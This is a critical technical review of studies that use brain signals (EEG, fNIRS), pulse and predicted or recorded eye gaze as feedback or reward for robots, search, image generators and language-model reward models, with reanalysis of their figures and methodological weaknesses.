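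The decoder's most harmful mistakes are those that depend on the situation. Suppose the right move at one point is to swing the arm close to a glass. This looks alarming, so the decoder reports an error 60% of the time and the move earns −0.2 on average. Stopping there is wrong but looks harmless, so the decoder reports an error only 40% of the time and stopping earns +0.2 on average. The arm will learn to stop, and more training will reinforce this. If the arm rarely gets near the glass, the decoder could still be 80% accurate overall, so checking its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

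### Cursors and robot arms

Iturrate and colleagues tested 12 people on a cursor with nine positions, a simulated robot arm with 13, and a real arm that pointed at 13 places on a panel. Each person first spent an average of 25 minutes watching about 350 movements, a fifth of them wrong, to train the decoder. The controller then started from random behavior and had 100 moves to learn to reach each target.

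Average decoder accuracy was between 72.5% and 74.3% in the three experiments. The devices reached their targets 12 to 13 times per 100 moves, compared with about 2.3 times for random movement. The two robot arms did about as well on targets that the team hadn't used to train the decoder. To check whether the decoder was detecting eye movements, the team tested whether it could tell left from right or up from down, and its accuracy was no better than chance. The main weakness is the comparison with random movement, which is easy to beat. By the end of a run on the original targets, both arms still needed about twice as many moves as the shortest route required.

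In *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (Zander, Krol and colleagues, 2016), participants didn't know that they were influencing the cursor. It jumped around a grid with a target in one corner. The team trained a decoder for each person on 600 random jumps, then made the cursor more likely to repeat directions that the decoder classified as correct. Sixteen people completed this stage.

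| Grid | Random cursor | Brain-guided cursor | Perfect feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 27 moves | 13 moves | 10 moves |
| 6 × 6 | 90 moves | 23 moves | 14 moves |

The figures are typical numbers of moves to reach the target. The result on the larger grid is more impressive because the decoder had no training data from it. But the feedback was implicit only in a limited sense, because the team had told participants to judge every jump as acceptable or not and to press one of two keys. The computer logged the key presses but didn't use them. Feeding them to the same learning algorithm would have shown how much accuracy the team lost by reading the judgments from the brain.

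Zander and colleagues also found that the brain response changed gradually with the angle between the cursor's jump and the target direction, but the cursor control used only a yes-or-no version of the response. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) criticizes earlier work for treating error-related potentials as yes-or-no triggers, because an agent could learn from a graded signal how bad a move was.

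In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017), a robot learned to respond to a person's hand gestures. After each gesture, the robot moved left, right or forward, and the person's EEG response was the only reward. Seven people used a simulated robot and seven a real one, with two people using both. The EEG decoder's average balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on correct and incorrect moves) was 91% with the simulated robot and 90% with the real one. The simulated robot chose the correct action 89% of the time and the real one 92%. Some of that success came from pre-training the learning algorithm on another person's gestures with perfect feedback. Better evidence of learning is that the simulated robot made significantly fewer mistakes in the second half of the session than in the first.

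Kim and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a right move and 0, not −1, for a wrong one. They gave the 1 only if two overlapping stretches of EEG were both free of an error signal. This design was sensible for a robot that seldom makes mistakes. The simulated robot was wrong on about 11% of moves. The decoder caught 95% of these mistakes but also raised false alarms on 14% of right moves, so fewer than half of its alarms were correct, and a strong penalty for every alarm would often have punished right moves.

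Missed mistakes do more harm, because they reward a wrong action. In the real-robot study, the decoder missed three of six mistakes for one person and three of seven for another, and their robots made the most errors. It caught every mistake for the other five people, but each had only four or five. With so few mistakes per person, the 90% average is much less certain than it looks.

Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, point out that fewer studies have used these signals for learning than for correcting a mistake on the spot. *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, by Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, is a well-known example of such correction. A Baxter robot began reaching for one of two objects and switched to the other if the decoder detected an error. Of the 12 participants,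 seven only watched and five controlled the robot. The team analyzed four of those five, excluding one who had been meditating.

Even when the team reanalyzed the recordings with all the data available, the decoder was right only 64% of the time for those four people, compared with 56% for shuffled labels. With two objects, the robot's final choice is right exactly when the decoder is, so the robot would have done better by keeping its first choice, which was right about 70% of the time. The team had set the decoder to catch more errors, even though this caused more false alarms, because a missed error could injure someone.

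When a decoder mistake made the robot abandon a correct choice, the person's brain produced a second response about twice as large. A decoder could detect this response with 87% accuracy, compared with 58% by chance. A robot could use it to undo a bad correction, though the team tested the idea only on recordings.

These are all laboratory results. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, a review of 13 studies, found that all of them were done in laboratories.

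### Adding the signal to a task's own reward

Watching every move quickly becomes impractical, since an agent may need many thousands of them. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, collected the human feedback before the agent started to learn. Five people watched sample runs of three simple games, in which they saw a cursor chase a target, a cart catch falling eggs, and an agent cross a maze. The team trained a model on the decoded responses to predict which moves people would consider right, and turned its predictions into an extra reward. The agent received

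$$r_{\text{task}} + 3e^{-k/80}\, r_{\text{brain}}$$

in its $k$-th game (here $e$ is the mathematical constant, not an error rate). The brain reward has a weight of 3 at the start, about 1.1 after 80 games and 0.02 after 400. This limits the damage from errors tied to particular situations, because the task's own reward eventually takes over. It also means that the brain signal mainly affects how fast the agent learns, and has little say in what counts as success.

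The team reports that agents learned 2.25 times as fast, with about 76% fewer human judgments. A decoder trained on one game also worked on another without retraining. If it had needed labeled examples from the second game, someone would already have had to know the right moves in that game.

Xu and colleagues made an unusual comparison between EEG and button presses. They asked online workers to label each move in a maze as right or wrong while the agent moved every 1.5 seconds. After the team removed people who had labeled fewer than half of the moves, the rest correctly marked 74% of right moves and 53% of wrong ones. When the agent moved every half second, these rates fell to 56% and 22%. The team concludes that EEG is more accurate. But the study compares anonymous workers at home with volunteers in a laboratory, and most of the workers said they needed 1.5 to 3 seconds per move. Some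 of the shortfall may also come from moves they didn't label. A fairer test would have the same people use both methods, with enough time between moves to press a button.

Later work has moved to harder control problems. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) added decoded EEG to the reward of a seven-joint robot arm that had to reach past obstacles. The arm learned faster than with a sparse reward, which the task gives only rarely. Its final success rate was sometimes higher too, depending on how much weight the brain signal had. The result for all participants used the best-performing weight, which might be different for a new user.

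Body signals can also serve as reward. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, trained a reward function on measurements of people's pulse, which changes when the nervous system prepares the body for danger. In a driving simulator, an agent given this extra reward learned faster and had fewer collisions while learning. The method suits driving because what makes a driver nervous is often dangerous. The same reward could mislead an agent in a task where people's hearts race because they are enjoying themselves.

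### NEURO-LOOP's decoders

NEURO-LOOP, a project at Tufts University, uses fNIRS instead of EEG. In the first full paper, Santaniello and colleagues tested whether they could tell how well an agent was doing from blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, but they didn't train an agent.

The 25 participants saw a robot arm picking up a block and placing it at a marked spot, a spacecraft landing on the moon, and the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird must fly through gaps between pipes. In the passive version, they watched a program play well and then, at a random point, start playing badly. In the active version, they controlled the agent themselves. The team left two people out of the analysis.

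The table gives F1 scores for how well each decoder tells good play from bad. F1 combines the share of the decoder's "bad play" flags that are correct with the share of all bad play that it flags. A perfect score is 1, and the paper gives chance as 0.50.

| Task | People in the training set | Unseen people | Unseen people after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, watching | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
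| Robot, controlling | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Moon landing, watching | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Moon landing, controlling | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Flappy Bird, watching | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Flappy Bird, controlling | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

The decoders averaged 0.49 on unseen people, which is no better than chance. Calibration with a fifth of the new person's data raised the average to 0.55, only slightly better than chance. The paper describes this as a gain of nearly 17%, but the averages in its table imply about 13%. Decoders that had to distinguish good, mediocre and terrible play scored 0.26 to 0.33 on unseen people, where chance is 0.33, and 0.35 to 0.51 after calibration.

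The team also trained models to predict how far each move was from the best one. The models explained about 80% of the variation for people in the training set. For unseen people in the active moon-landing task, they explained 1%, or 23% after calibration with 30% of the person's data. The drop from 80% to 1% could mean that brains differ greatly between people, but the 80% could also be inflated, because the team cut the recordings into overlapping windows and doesn't describe any step to keep neighboring windows from being split between training and test data.

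*Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same three tasks, gave higher scores, with an F1 of up to 0.86 using a reduced set of features. It also found that most models performed poorly on new people. Boredom may partly explain the weak results, since participants in the later paper described watching the spacecraft and the bird as boring.

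### Training a robot on the recordings

In July 2026 the team followed up with *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), which used the existing recordings of 21 people in the block-moving task to train a simulated robot. At a chosen point in training, the robot learned from the moves in the recordings as well as its own. The baseline robot got the same moves without the brain signal, which is a good control because the recorded moves could be useful by themselves.

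For each recorded move, the decoder estimated whether the move was good and how confident it was. The team then replaced a quantity $x$ in the learning algorithm with

$$(x + c\,\mu)\,\beta$$

where $c$ is the confidence, $\mu$ is the typical value of $x$ for moves in the predicted class, and $\beta$ is an adjustable weight. They tried this with $x$ as the reward, the value target and the replay priority.

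Adjusting the value target helped most. Changing the priority helped slightly, and changing the reward gave little or no improvement. Adjusting all three together did about as well as adjusting the value target alone. The signal was most useful at the start of training, and adding it no longer helped once the robot was succeeding more than 20% of the time.

The team suggests that value targets work better because they affect the robot's behavior most directly. But the reward is part of the value target, so with $\beta = 1$, adding a number to either one has the same effect on an update. The two versions differ in the size of the number added. Typical rewards for a single move may be similar for good and bad moves, while typical values, which include future rewards, can be far apart. The reward version might therefore have worked with a larger adjustment. The team compares its result with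 *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, where agents with brain feedback performed about as well as agents with a dense reward, which scores every step. That isn't really the same finding, since matching a dense reward would be a success for a signal meant to replace one.

More importantly, the robot may not have learned from people's brains at all. According to the paper, the team trained each decoder on "all available participant data" and then applied it to the same recordings. The team doesn't report keeping any recordings back for the robot. The decoders' F1 scores, 0.67 to 0.72 for two classes, match the earlier paper's scores on held-back windows, so the team may have kept the original split, with 60% of windows for training. Even then, the decoder would already have trained on most of the recordings used for the robot.

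This matters because a decoder can partly memorize its training labels. In these recordings, the labels come from the program that made the robot play well or badly, and from comparing each move with those of ten near-optimal controllers. A decoder that had memorized them would give the robot expert feedback that didn't come from anyone's brain. The team also randomly flipped the decoder's outputs, and the improvement shrank as the noise increased. This shows that the outputs had to be correct to be useful, but it doesn't rule out memorization, because memorized outputs would also be correct.

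A better test would train the decoder on some participants and give the robot only recordings from others. The earlier results suggest that this would be much harder. If F1 roughly equals accuracy, a drop from 0.72 to 0.54 would reduce the average decoded value of a plus-or-minus-one reward from 0.44 of its true value to 0.08. The robot would then need more than 30 times as many readings to learn the same thing.

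Timing is another difficulty. The follow-up used four-second windows, which are shorter than the fNIRS signal's lag of 5 to 7 seconds. If each window ends at the move it labels, it doesn't include the blood-oxygen response to that move. The decoder can still succeed because once the program starts playing badly, it continues until the end of the attempt. The response to earlier bad moves is therefore a good guide to the current one. Decoding would be harder with a robot that makes one mistake and then recovers.

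Even a decoder that passed all these tests would have learned to recognize mistakes as defined by the near-optimal controllers, which may differ from what the watcher considers a mistake. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest finding labels that capture people's preferences more directly. This seriously limits the method's use for alignment, because developers who already have ten near-optimal controllers can train the robot on those without recording anyone's brain signals.

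Kim and colleagues' real-robot study came closer to measuring what the person wanted, because participants chose their own gestures and the team had to check videos afterwards to see whether the robot had obeyed. But whether a robot obeyed is still a factual question, while how fast it should move when handing someone a cup is a matter of taste, so no controller can supply the right label. To test a decoder on such preferences, researchers would have to ask the watchers what they thought of a sample of handovers, then see whether the decoder agrees with the watcher or the controller when the two disagree.

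## Steering search engines and image generators with EEG

Someone who types "tea" into a search engine may want prices, health advice or brewing instructions, and the query doesn't show which. One remedy is relevance feedback, in which the user marks the relevant results and the search engine uses those marks to improve the rest. A classic version, published by Rocchio in 1971, represents the query and every document as a vector, or list of numbers, and moves the query toward the average of the relevant documents. Few people mark results, so companies mostly rely on clicks and reading time.

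EEG can replace clicks as feedback for a search engine or image generator. The computer records when a word, search result or picture appears and extracts the next second or two of EEG. A decoder then estimates whether the item was relevant, often using the P300 response to rare or relevant items. The system uses this estimate to update the query or its model of what the user wants.

### Finding documents from words people read

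*Natural brain-information interfaces* (Eugster, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2016) tested this on 15 people reading Wikipedia. In each of eight tasks, participants saw two topics, such as atoms and money, and chose one as relevant. They then read the first six sentences of both articles, alternating between the two, and later marked which words had been relevant. For each participant, the team trained a decoder on seven tasks and used it to score the words in the eighth.

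Relevant words produced a more positive voltage than irrelevant ones, most clearly between 0.5 and 0.85 seconds after the word appeared. This difference may combine two effects. Words that matter to a task can produce a P300 or a similar later positive response, while words that don't fit their context produce a negative response at about 0.4 seconds, called the N400. The same team found both patterns in a 2014 study in which people looked for words belonging to a search category.

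Some relevant words are useless for searching because they appear in so many documents, so the system gave more weight to words that were frequent in one document but rare in the collection, a measure called tf-idf. It used the decoded words to search about four million Wikipedia articles. In one example, the decoder rated "matter" and "atomic" highest, and the top ten results were closely related to atoms.

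The decoder performed better than one trained on random feedback for 13 of the 15 people. The team dropped the other two. For 10 of the remaining 13, experts rated the retrieved documents significantly higher than documents retrieved with random feedback.

Random feedback is a weak comparison. The words people marked as relevant had a median tf-idf of 5.00, compared with 1.46 for the rest, and Eugster and colleagues cite evidence that the brain responds differently to common and rare words. A decoder that could only tell rare words like "nucleus" from common ones like "the" might therefore have retrieved better documents than random feedback did. But it would also have picked out rare words from the article on money, so a fairer test would compare relevant words with equally rare words from the other article.

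### Adding EEG to clicks

Ye, Xie and colleagues at Tsinghua University directly compared EEG with clicks in *Relevance Feedback with Brain Signals* (2023). They recorded 21 people doing 979 search tasks. Each result appeared by itself, and participants couldn't click on it for two seconds, which kept the brain activity involved in clicking out of the recording. If a participant then opened the page, the team recorded another two seconds of EEG while the participant looked at it. Participants later rated everything they had seen.

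The decoder's AUC was about 0.70, meaning it gave a relevant item a higher score than an irrelevant one about 70% of the time. The team trained and tested it in the order the recordings were made, as a real system would have to. They then combined its output with clicks and a language model's estimate of how well each page matched the query. The table shows how close the top ten results came to the ideal order, where 1 is perfect.

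| Information used | Pages not yet seen | Pages already seen |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.321 | 0.561 |
| Text and EEG | 0.337 | 0.697 |
| Text and clicks | 0.369 | 0.716 |
| Text, clicks and EEG | 0.375 | 0.769 |

Clicks were more useful than EEG for ordering both unseen and seen pages. Adding EEG to clicks improved the order of unseen pages by 1.5% and of seen pages by 7.4%. The paper's introduction gives 8.8% for unseen pages, which appears to come from another method that adjusts the weight of each signal for each search. Reordering pages that a user has already seen comes too late to help that user, but it could help the next person with a similar question.

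The gain on unseen pages came mainly from searches in which the user hadn't clicked on anything yet, where it was 3.7%. After the first click, EEG made no significant difference. This makes sense, because participants rated about 22% of the results they hadn't clicked on as at least partly relevant. An earlier Tsinghua study found that EEG could help detect when people don't click because the answer is already visible in the search results.

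EEG can also help detect when a user has clicked on an irrelevant result. About 22% of clicks led to pages that participants then rated as irrelevant, which can't be detected from the click alone. Time spent on the page might indicate this, but Ye and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison. They also skipped slower methods of removing eye and muscle activity from the EEG, to keep the system fast enough for live use. The largest difference between relevant and irrelevant pages was at an electrode in the middle of the forehead, close to the eyes. Eye tracking or reading time might therefore provide some of the same gain.

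More recent projects try to get the query from the brain. According to *Brain-Machine Interfaces & Information Retrieval Challenges and Opportunities* (2025), the Tsinghua group has since worked on expanding queries with meaning decoded from brain signals. *Towards Brain Passage Retrieval* (2024) uses EEG in place of a typed query to search for passages of text, and *Cross-Sensory Brain Passage Retrieval* (2026) extends the idea from reading to listening. These systems need much more information from the recording, because they have to determine what the person is looking for and not just whether she has found it. Several EEG-to-text models did no better with real EEG than with noise, so these systems also need to be tested with noise.

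### Pooling reactions across people

Recommendation systems often use collaborative filtering. If two people have liked the same films, the system recommends to each what the other has enjoyed. Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2021), in *Collaborative Filtering with Preferences Inferred from Brain Signals*, tried this with ratings decoded from EEG. They showed 31 people 240 computer-generated faces, two per second, and asked them to make a mental note of each face they found attractive. Each face appeared six times over three blocks. After each block, they clicked on the faces they had liked, which gave every face a score from 0 to 3.

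For each person, a decoder learned to predict these scores from EEG. The team put the predictions into a table with a row for each person and a column for each face, deleted some entries, and used a collaborative filter to predict the missing scores from the rest. The typical error was 0.29, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.53 for random guessing. Before the team pooled the predictions, the two types of decoder had errors of 0.35 and 0.41.

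Comparing the decoders with random guesses makes these results look better than they are. The guesses came from roughly the same distribution as the real scores, so their own variation added to their error. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, such guesses have a typical error of about $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, while always predicting the average score has an error of $\sigma$. Random guessing had an error of 0.53, so always predicting the average would have an error of roughly 0.37 to 0.4. Compared with that baseline, the individual decoders were of little use, but the pooled predictions were still clearly better.

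Pooling may have helped because people largely agree about which faces are attractive. Averaging 30 noisy readings of a face gives a good estimate of its popularity, which helps predict what the next person will think of it. To show that the system had learned individual taste, Davis and colleagues would have to beat a prediction based on each face's popularity. They also describe leaving out one item at a time, so other showings of the same face may have stayed in the training data and inflated accuracy.

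### Averaging faces

An image generator can use the same feedback to make new images. *Neuroadaptive modelling for generating images matching perceptual categories* (Kangassalo, Spapé and Ruotsalo, 2020) used a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator, trained on photographs of celebrities. The network turns any list of 512 numbers, called a latent vector, into a realistic face. Similar vectors give similar faces, so a vector between two others usually gives a blend of their faces.

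Participants looked for faces in a category, such as smiling or old, as faces appeared at two per second. The decoder gave each face a relevance score $y_i$ of 1 if it was at least 70% confident that the face matched, and 0 otherwise. The program then averaged the latent vectors $z_i$ of the matching faces:

$$\hat{z} = \frac{\sum_i y_i z_i}{\sum_i y_i}$$

Suppose a latent vector had only two numbers, the first higher for a broader smile and the second higher for an older face. (In a real latent vector, features like these are usually spread over many numbers.) A participant looking for smiles sees three faces:

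- $z_1 = (0.8,\ 1.2)$, an older person smiling
- $z_2 = (-1.0,\ 0.4)$, a slightly older person frowning
- $z_3 = (1.0,\ -0.8)$, a younger person smiling

If the decoder scores the three faces 1, 0 and 1, the new vector is $(z_1 + z_3)/2 = (0.9,\ 0.2)$. The smile remains because both matching faces are smiling, while their ages nearly cancel out. If the decoder also wrongly gives the frowning face a 1, the average becomes about $(0.27,\ 0.27)$, and most of the smile disappears.

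The decoder's mistakes matter less when it selects more faces. If smiling faces have a first number of 1 and the others −1, and each face the decoder selects has an 80% chance of smiling, the expected average is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, which is still a clear smile. With dozens of faces, the actual average is likely to be close to 0.6. In the experiment, the decoder selected between 5 and 60 faces for each task.

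The team analyzed data from 30 people, each of whom did eight tasks: male, female, young, old, blond, dark-haired, smiling and not smiling. They trained each task's decoder on the same person's other tasks, leaving out the opposite category so that it couldn't simply learn that blond faces are brighter. The decoders' average AUC was 0.789.

One to three months later, the participants came back and picked out the faces that matched each category. Neither they nor the assistant running the test knew how each face had been made. They chose 90% of the faces made from the decoder's matches, 42.3% of those made from randomly selected faces, and 2.5% of those made from faces the decoder had rejected. On a five-point scale of how well the face fit the category, the averages were 4.61, 2.95 and 1.09, respectively.

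This is strong evidence that EEG can supply the feedback, but the feedback recovered a category that the experimenters had chosen. Each task showed 280 faces over 2 minutes and 20 seconds, and identifying one of eight categories conveys at most three bits. That is at most about 0.02 bits per second, which is much slower than typing the category's name, such as "smiling".

*Brain Supervised Image Editing* (2022) used EEG labels from 30 people to learn how to change a face in an image generator's latent space, for example to make it look older. The edits were about as good as those learned from manual labels.

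In the other study, *Brain-computer interface for generating personally attractive images* (2021), Spapé, Davis and colleagues asked 30 people to pay attention to faces they found attractive, then used their EEG responses to generate new faces. In a double-blind test against matched controls, the new faces fit the participants' preferences more than 80% of the time, according to the University of Helsinki. New Atlas reported 87%.

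This is closer to what a chatbot developer needs, because the experimenter can't look up which faces a person finds attractive. But a face that nearly everyone likes would also do well in this test. Showing participants faces generated from other people's recordings would show how much of the result depended on individual taste. Ruotsalo told Inverse, a science and technology news site, that EEG is too imprecise to show whether someone likes a particular lip shape, and works more like a yes-or-no swipe on a dating app.

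These studies may also be less independent than they look. Kangassalo's and Davis's participants had the same age range (18 to 45) and standard deviation in age (7.14 years), so the two teams probably recorded mostly the same people.

### Doing without calibration

All these systems learn from examples with known answers. In the Tsinghua study, a decoder trained on other people's recordings had an AUC of 0.603 for search results, compared with 0.681 for one trained on the user's own. The personal decoder did worse than the general one until it had about 100 examples, so the system started with the general decoder and switched to the personal one later.

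In *Self-Calibrating BCIs*, Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo (2025) tried to remove the need for labels. Participants kept a target face in mind while other faces appeared, some more similar to it than others. The program isn't given the target, so it tests many guesses. For each guess, it calculates the distance in latent space between the guessed face and every displayed face, then trains a simple model to predict those distances from EEG. It repeats the training with shuffled EEG. If the guess is right, real EEG should predict the distances much better than shuffled EEG, because the distances match what the person was reacting to.

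On average, the true target ranked between sixth and seventh out of 60 candidates, compared with about 30th by chance. When the program searched a simplified latent space for the best face, the face it chose was usually too close to the target for people to tell them apart, judging by a separate test.

However, the program pooled 9,234 responses from 29 people who had been given different target faces, so it didn't recover the face one person had in mind from her own recording. To combine the responses, the team replaced the faces people had seen with new ones at the same distances from a single target, which meant that the EEG in the test was paired with faces nobody had looked at. Grizou and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the method in real time or on new people.

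### From faces to longer material

In most of these experiments, users didn't see results based on their responses while they were still responding. Kangassalo's team says that generating images live took too much computing power, and the Tsinghua team reordered search results after the sessions ended. A live system could let users correct its mistakes, but it could also make them worse. For example, if the decoder classifies surprise as interest, the next round will contain more surprising items.

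Newer image systems can respond to the user during a session, as Zhang and Shen's prompt-rewriting picture generator does. *From thought to visual composition* (Zhang, Kleinsmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof of concept that uses brain signals to help designers blend elements of several images. *MindPilot* (2026) instead aims to change the viewer's brain activity. It connects EEG to a diffusion model, which makes a picture by gradually removing noise from a random pattern.

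Even with better generators, decoding still depends on the conditions that made the EEG readable. Participants knew what they were looking for, and Kangassalo's experiment deliberately limited matching faces to 20 in every 70 and never showed two in a row. These conditions are ideal for producing a P300. The decoder gets much less information from someone who is browsing without a goal or choosing between two good answers.

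The items were also short. Each face or word appeared at a known moment and the response followed within a second, so the computer could match the response to the item. A chatbot answer may take a minute to read, and the reader may change her mind halfway through. A developer could score each word separately, as Eugster and colleagues did, but a word that is relevant to the question can still be part of a wrong answer. Averaging 30 smiling faces produces a smiling face, but developers can't average 30 answers about tax law into a better one, so they would have to use the EEG to choose between complete answers.

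## Using gaze and reading time as reward for language models

An eye tracker records which words a reader is looking at, so researchers can link her reactions to particular parts of a long chatbot answer more easily than with EEG. Eye tracking also uses eye movements as its signal, whereas in EEG they can mislead the decoder.

### What eye movements can reveal

A reader's eyes rest on a word for a fraction of a second, then jump to another. Each rest is called a fixation, and a jump back to earlier text is called a regression. Gaze duration is the time a reader spends on a word before her eyes first leave it, and total reading time also includes any later returns. If her eyes rest on the word "deductible" for 0.3 seconds, move on, and come back for another 0.5 seconds, the gaze duration is 0.3 seconds and the total reading time is 0.8 seconds.

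These measures change when something is wrong with the text. According to research reviewed in *AlEYEgnment* (Bondar, Reich and Jäger, 2025), grammatical errors tend to cause longer first fixations and quick regressions, while implausible statements mostly affect later measures, such as total reading time.

Reading time is harder to interpret as a sign of approval. Someone who spends ten seconds on a sentence about claiming rent as a business expense may be interested, struggling with the wording, or doubting that it's true. In *Feedback beyond accuracy*, Van der Sluis compared the eye movements of 30 people reading 18 news articles with their opinions of each article. Eye movements explained about 50% of the variation in how understandable readers found the articles, but only 30% of the variation in how interesting they found them.

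### How GazeReward works

Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, built GazeReward, a reward model that uses eye-movement data without recording anyone's eyes. It has four steps:

1. A gaze predictor reads the prompt and answer and estimates how people would look at each token (a word or part of a word). The team tried two predictors. One estimates total reading time, and the other estimates five measures, including the number of fixations.
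2. A small neural network converts each token's estimates into a vector of the same length as the reward model's text embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens themselves.
3. The system joins the two kinds of vector. In one version, GazeConcat, it places the gaze vectors before the text embeddings. In the other, GazeAdd, it adds each gaze vector to the embedding of the matching token.
4. The reward model produces a score, and the team trains it with the usual pairwise loss. The gaze predictor doesn't change during training.

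The team used two datasets of human preferences, OASST1 (about 6,600 training pairs) and HelpSteer2 (about 5,900). They built reward models from Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 3 8B. Meta had already trained one of those versions, Instruct, on human preferences. The table shows how often each reward model scored the preferred answer higher, with the range across the ways of adding gaze.

| Dataset | Base model | Text only | With predicted gaze |
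|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 68.3–71.5% |
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 68.9–70.2% |
| OASST1 | Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 67.6–71.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 57.9–62.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.7% | 58.5–62.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 56.0–58.7% |

Every version with gaze outperformed its text-only counterpart, but the test sets are small. OASST1 has 416 test pairs, so a gain of four percentage points is about 17 pairs.

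### Why predicted gaze might help

GazeReward can't know what any particular reader thought, because it calculates the gaze from the text. If one annotator loves an answer and another hates it, both get the same predicted gaze. In terms of information,

$$I(P;\, x, f(x)) = I(P;\, x)$$

Here $P$ is the reader's preference, $x$ is the text and $f(x)$ is the gaze predicted from the text. The equation means that someone who already has the text learns nothing more about the preference from the predicted gaze.

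Predicted gaze can still help a model learn from limited data. The predictors learned from recordings of people reading ordinary English text, so their output reflects which words people tend to look at. *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling* (Galliamov, Titov and Pershin, 2025) found that predicted gaze was highest for verbs and nouns and very low for words like "the" and "to". A reward model might eventually learn by itself that nouns and verbs matter more, but predicted gaze provides this information from the start.

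The improvement might also have little to do with human reading and come instead from GazeReward's extra trainable network or, in the GazeConcat version, its longer input. To test this, researchers could shuffle the predicted reading times among the words of each answer, or replace them with word lengths, and retrain the model. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report no such control.

Their text-only models were also easy to beat. On RewardBench, a separate test where guessing scores about 50%, the text-only models trained on OASST1 scored 50.9%, 46.9% and 41.2%. The best versions with gaze scored 58% to 61%. The paper's reported gain of over 40% for Mistral is relative to a text-only score below chance.

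Galliamov and colleagues tested predicted gaze in full RLHF training. In one method they used a reward model like GazeReward. In the other they used an ordinary reward model and divided its score $R$ among the answer's tokens:

$$r_i = R\,\frac{e^{t_i}}{\sum_j e^{t_j}}$$

where $t_i$ is the predicted reading time of token $i$. A token that people would look at for longer gets more of the credit or blame. With this method, training leveled off after about 22 steps instead of 41 for one language model and 31 instead of 53 for another. The gaze-based reward model gave a similar speedup. Final quality, as scored by a separate reward model, was about the same with and without gaze.

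However, Galliamov and colleagues cite an earlier method that also sped up training by dividing the reward among tokens, using the reward model's attention weights instead of gaze data. They compared their own method only with ordinary RLHF, so the speedup may come from dividing the reward among tokens rather than from using gaze to divide it.

### Spreading attention around the point of gaze

People take in more than the word they are looking at. In English, a reader gets useful information from about 3 or 4 letters to the left of where her eyes rest and 14 or 15 to the right. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, added this to GazeReward. Their system takes the predicted reading time of token $j$ and shares it with each nearby token $i$ in proportion to

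$$\exp\left(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The reward model learns two values of the width $\sigma$ during training, one for tokens to the left and one for tokens to the right. For Llama 3 8B on OASST1, the learned widths averaged 0.80 on the left and 3.47 on the right. With these widths, about 19% of the reading time of a token in the middle of a long text stays on that token, 9% goes to tokens on its left, and 72% goes to tokens on its right.

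The team also tried simpler ways of spreading the time. The table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation across six training runs.

| How the system treats predicted reading time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leaves it on the original token | 69.2% ± 4.9 |
| Shares it equally with one token to the left and four to the right | 70.2% ± 1.2 |
| Spreads it with fixed widths, four times wider to the right | 71.5% ± 2.3 |
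| Learns one width for both sides | 74.2% ± 1.9 |
| Learns a separate width for each side | 74.8% ± 1.3 |

Learning one width for both sides accounted for five points of the 5.6-point improvement. The remaining 0.6 is well within the variation between runs, so there is little evidence that copying the lopsided shape of human attention helped. On HelpSteer2, where accuracy rose from 59.5% to 62.6%, the learned spread was wider to the left, the opposite of the human pattern when reading English. The largest gain was on another dataset, UltraFeedback, where accuracy rose from 65.7% to 74.2%.

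Spreading the predicted times can't add information about readers, because the system calculates the new values from the old ones, so the gain must come from making the input easier to learn from. Lee and colleagues suggest that smoothing makes the model less sensitive to errors in individual token predictions, which fits the smaller variation between runs. This makes it more plausible that GazeReward's improvement also came partly from easier training. Lee and colleagues' main results don't include a text-only model, so they don't show how much the predicted gaze itself contributes.

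### What recorded gaze adds

Recordings of real readers can contain information about their reactions that isn't in the text. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded 24 people who read pairs of chatbot answers, one answer at a time, and then chose between them. People spent slightly more time per word on the answers they rejected, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, picking the answer read faster per word would match the reader's choice about 58% of the time.

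The team also ran a gaze predictor on the same answers, and the predicted difference in reading time was smaller than the recorded one, at 0.12 standard deviations. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the difference was 0.26 standard deviations with recorded gaze and not significant with predicted gaze. The predictor therefore seems to miss part of how people respond to a worse answer.

But "rejected" here refers to the original OASST1 labels, not the choices of the people whose eyes the team recorded. The team also averaged the measurements when several participants had read the same answer. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether gaze reveals one person's opinion. The preferred answers were also longer, and people may skim long answers, which would reduce reading time per word even if readers didn't like those answers more.

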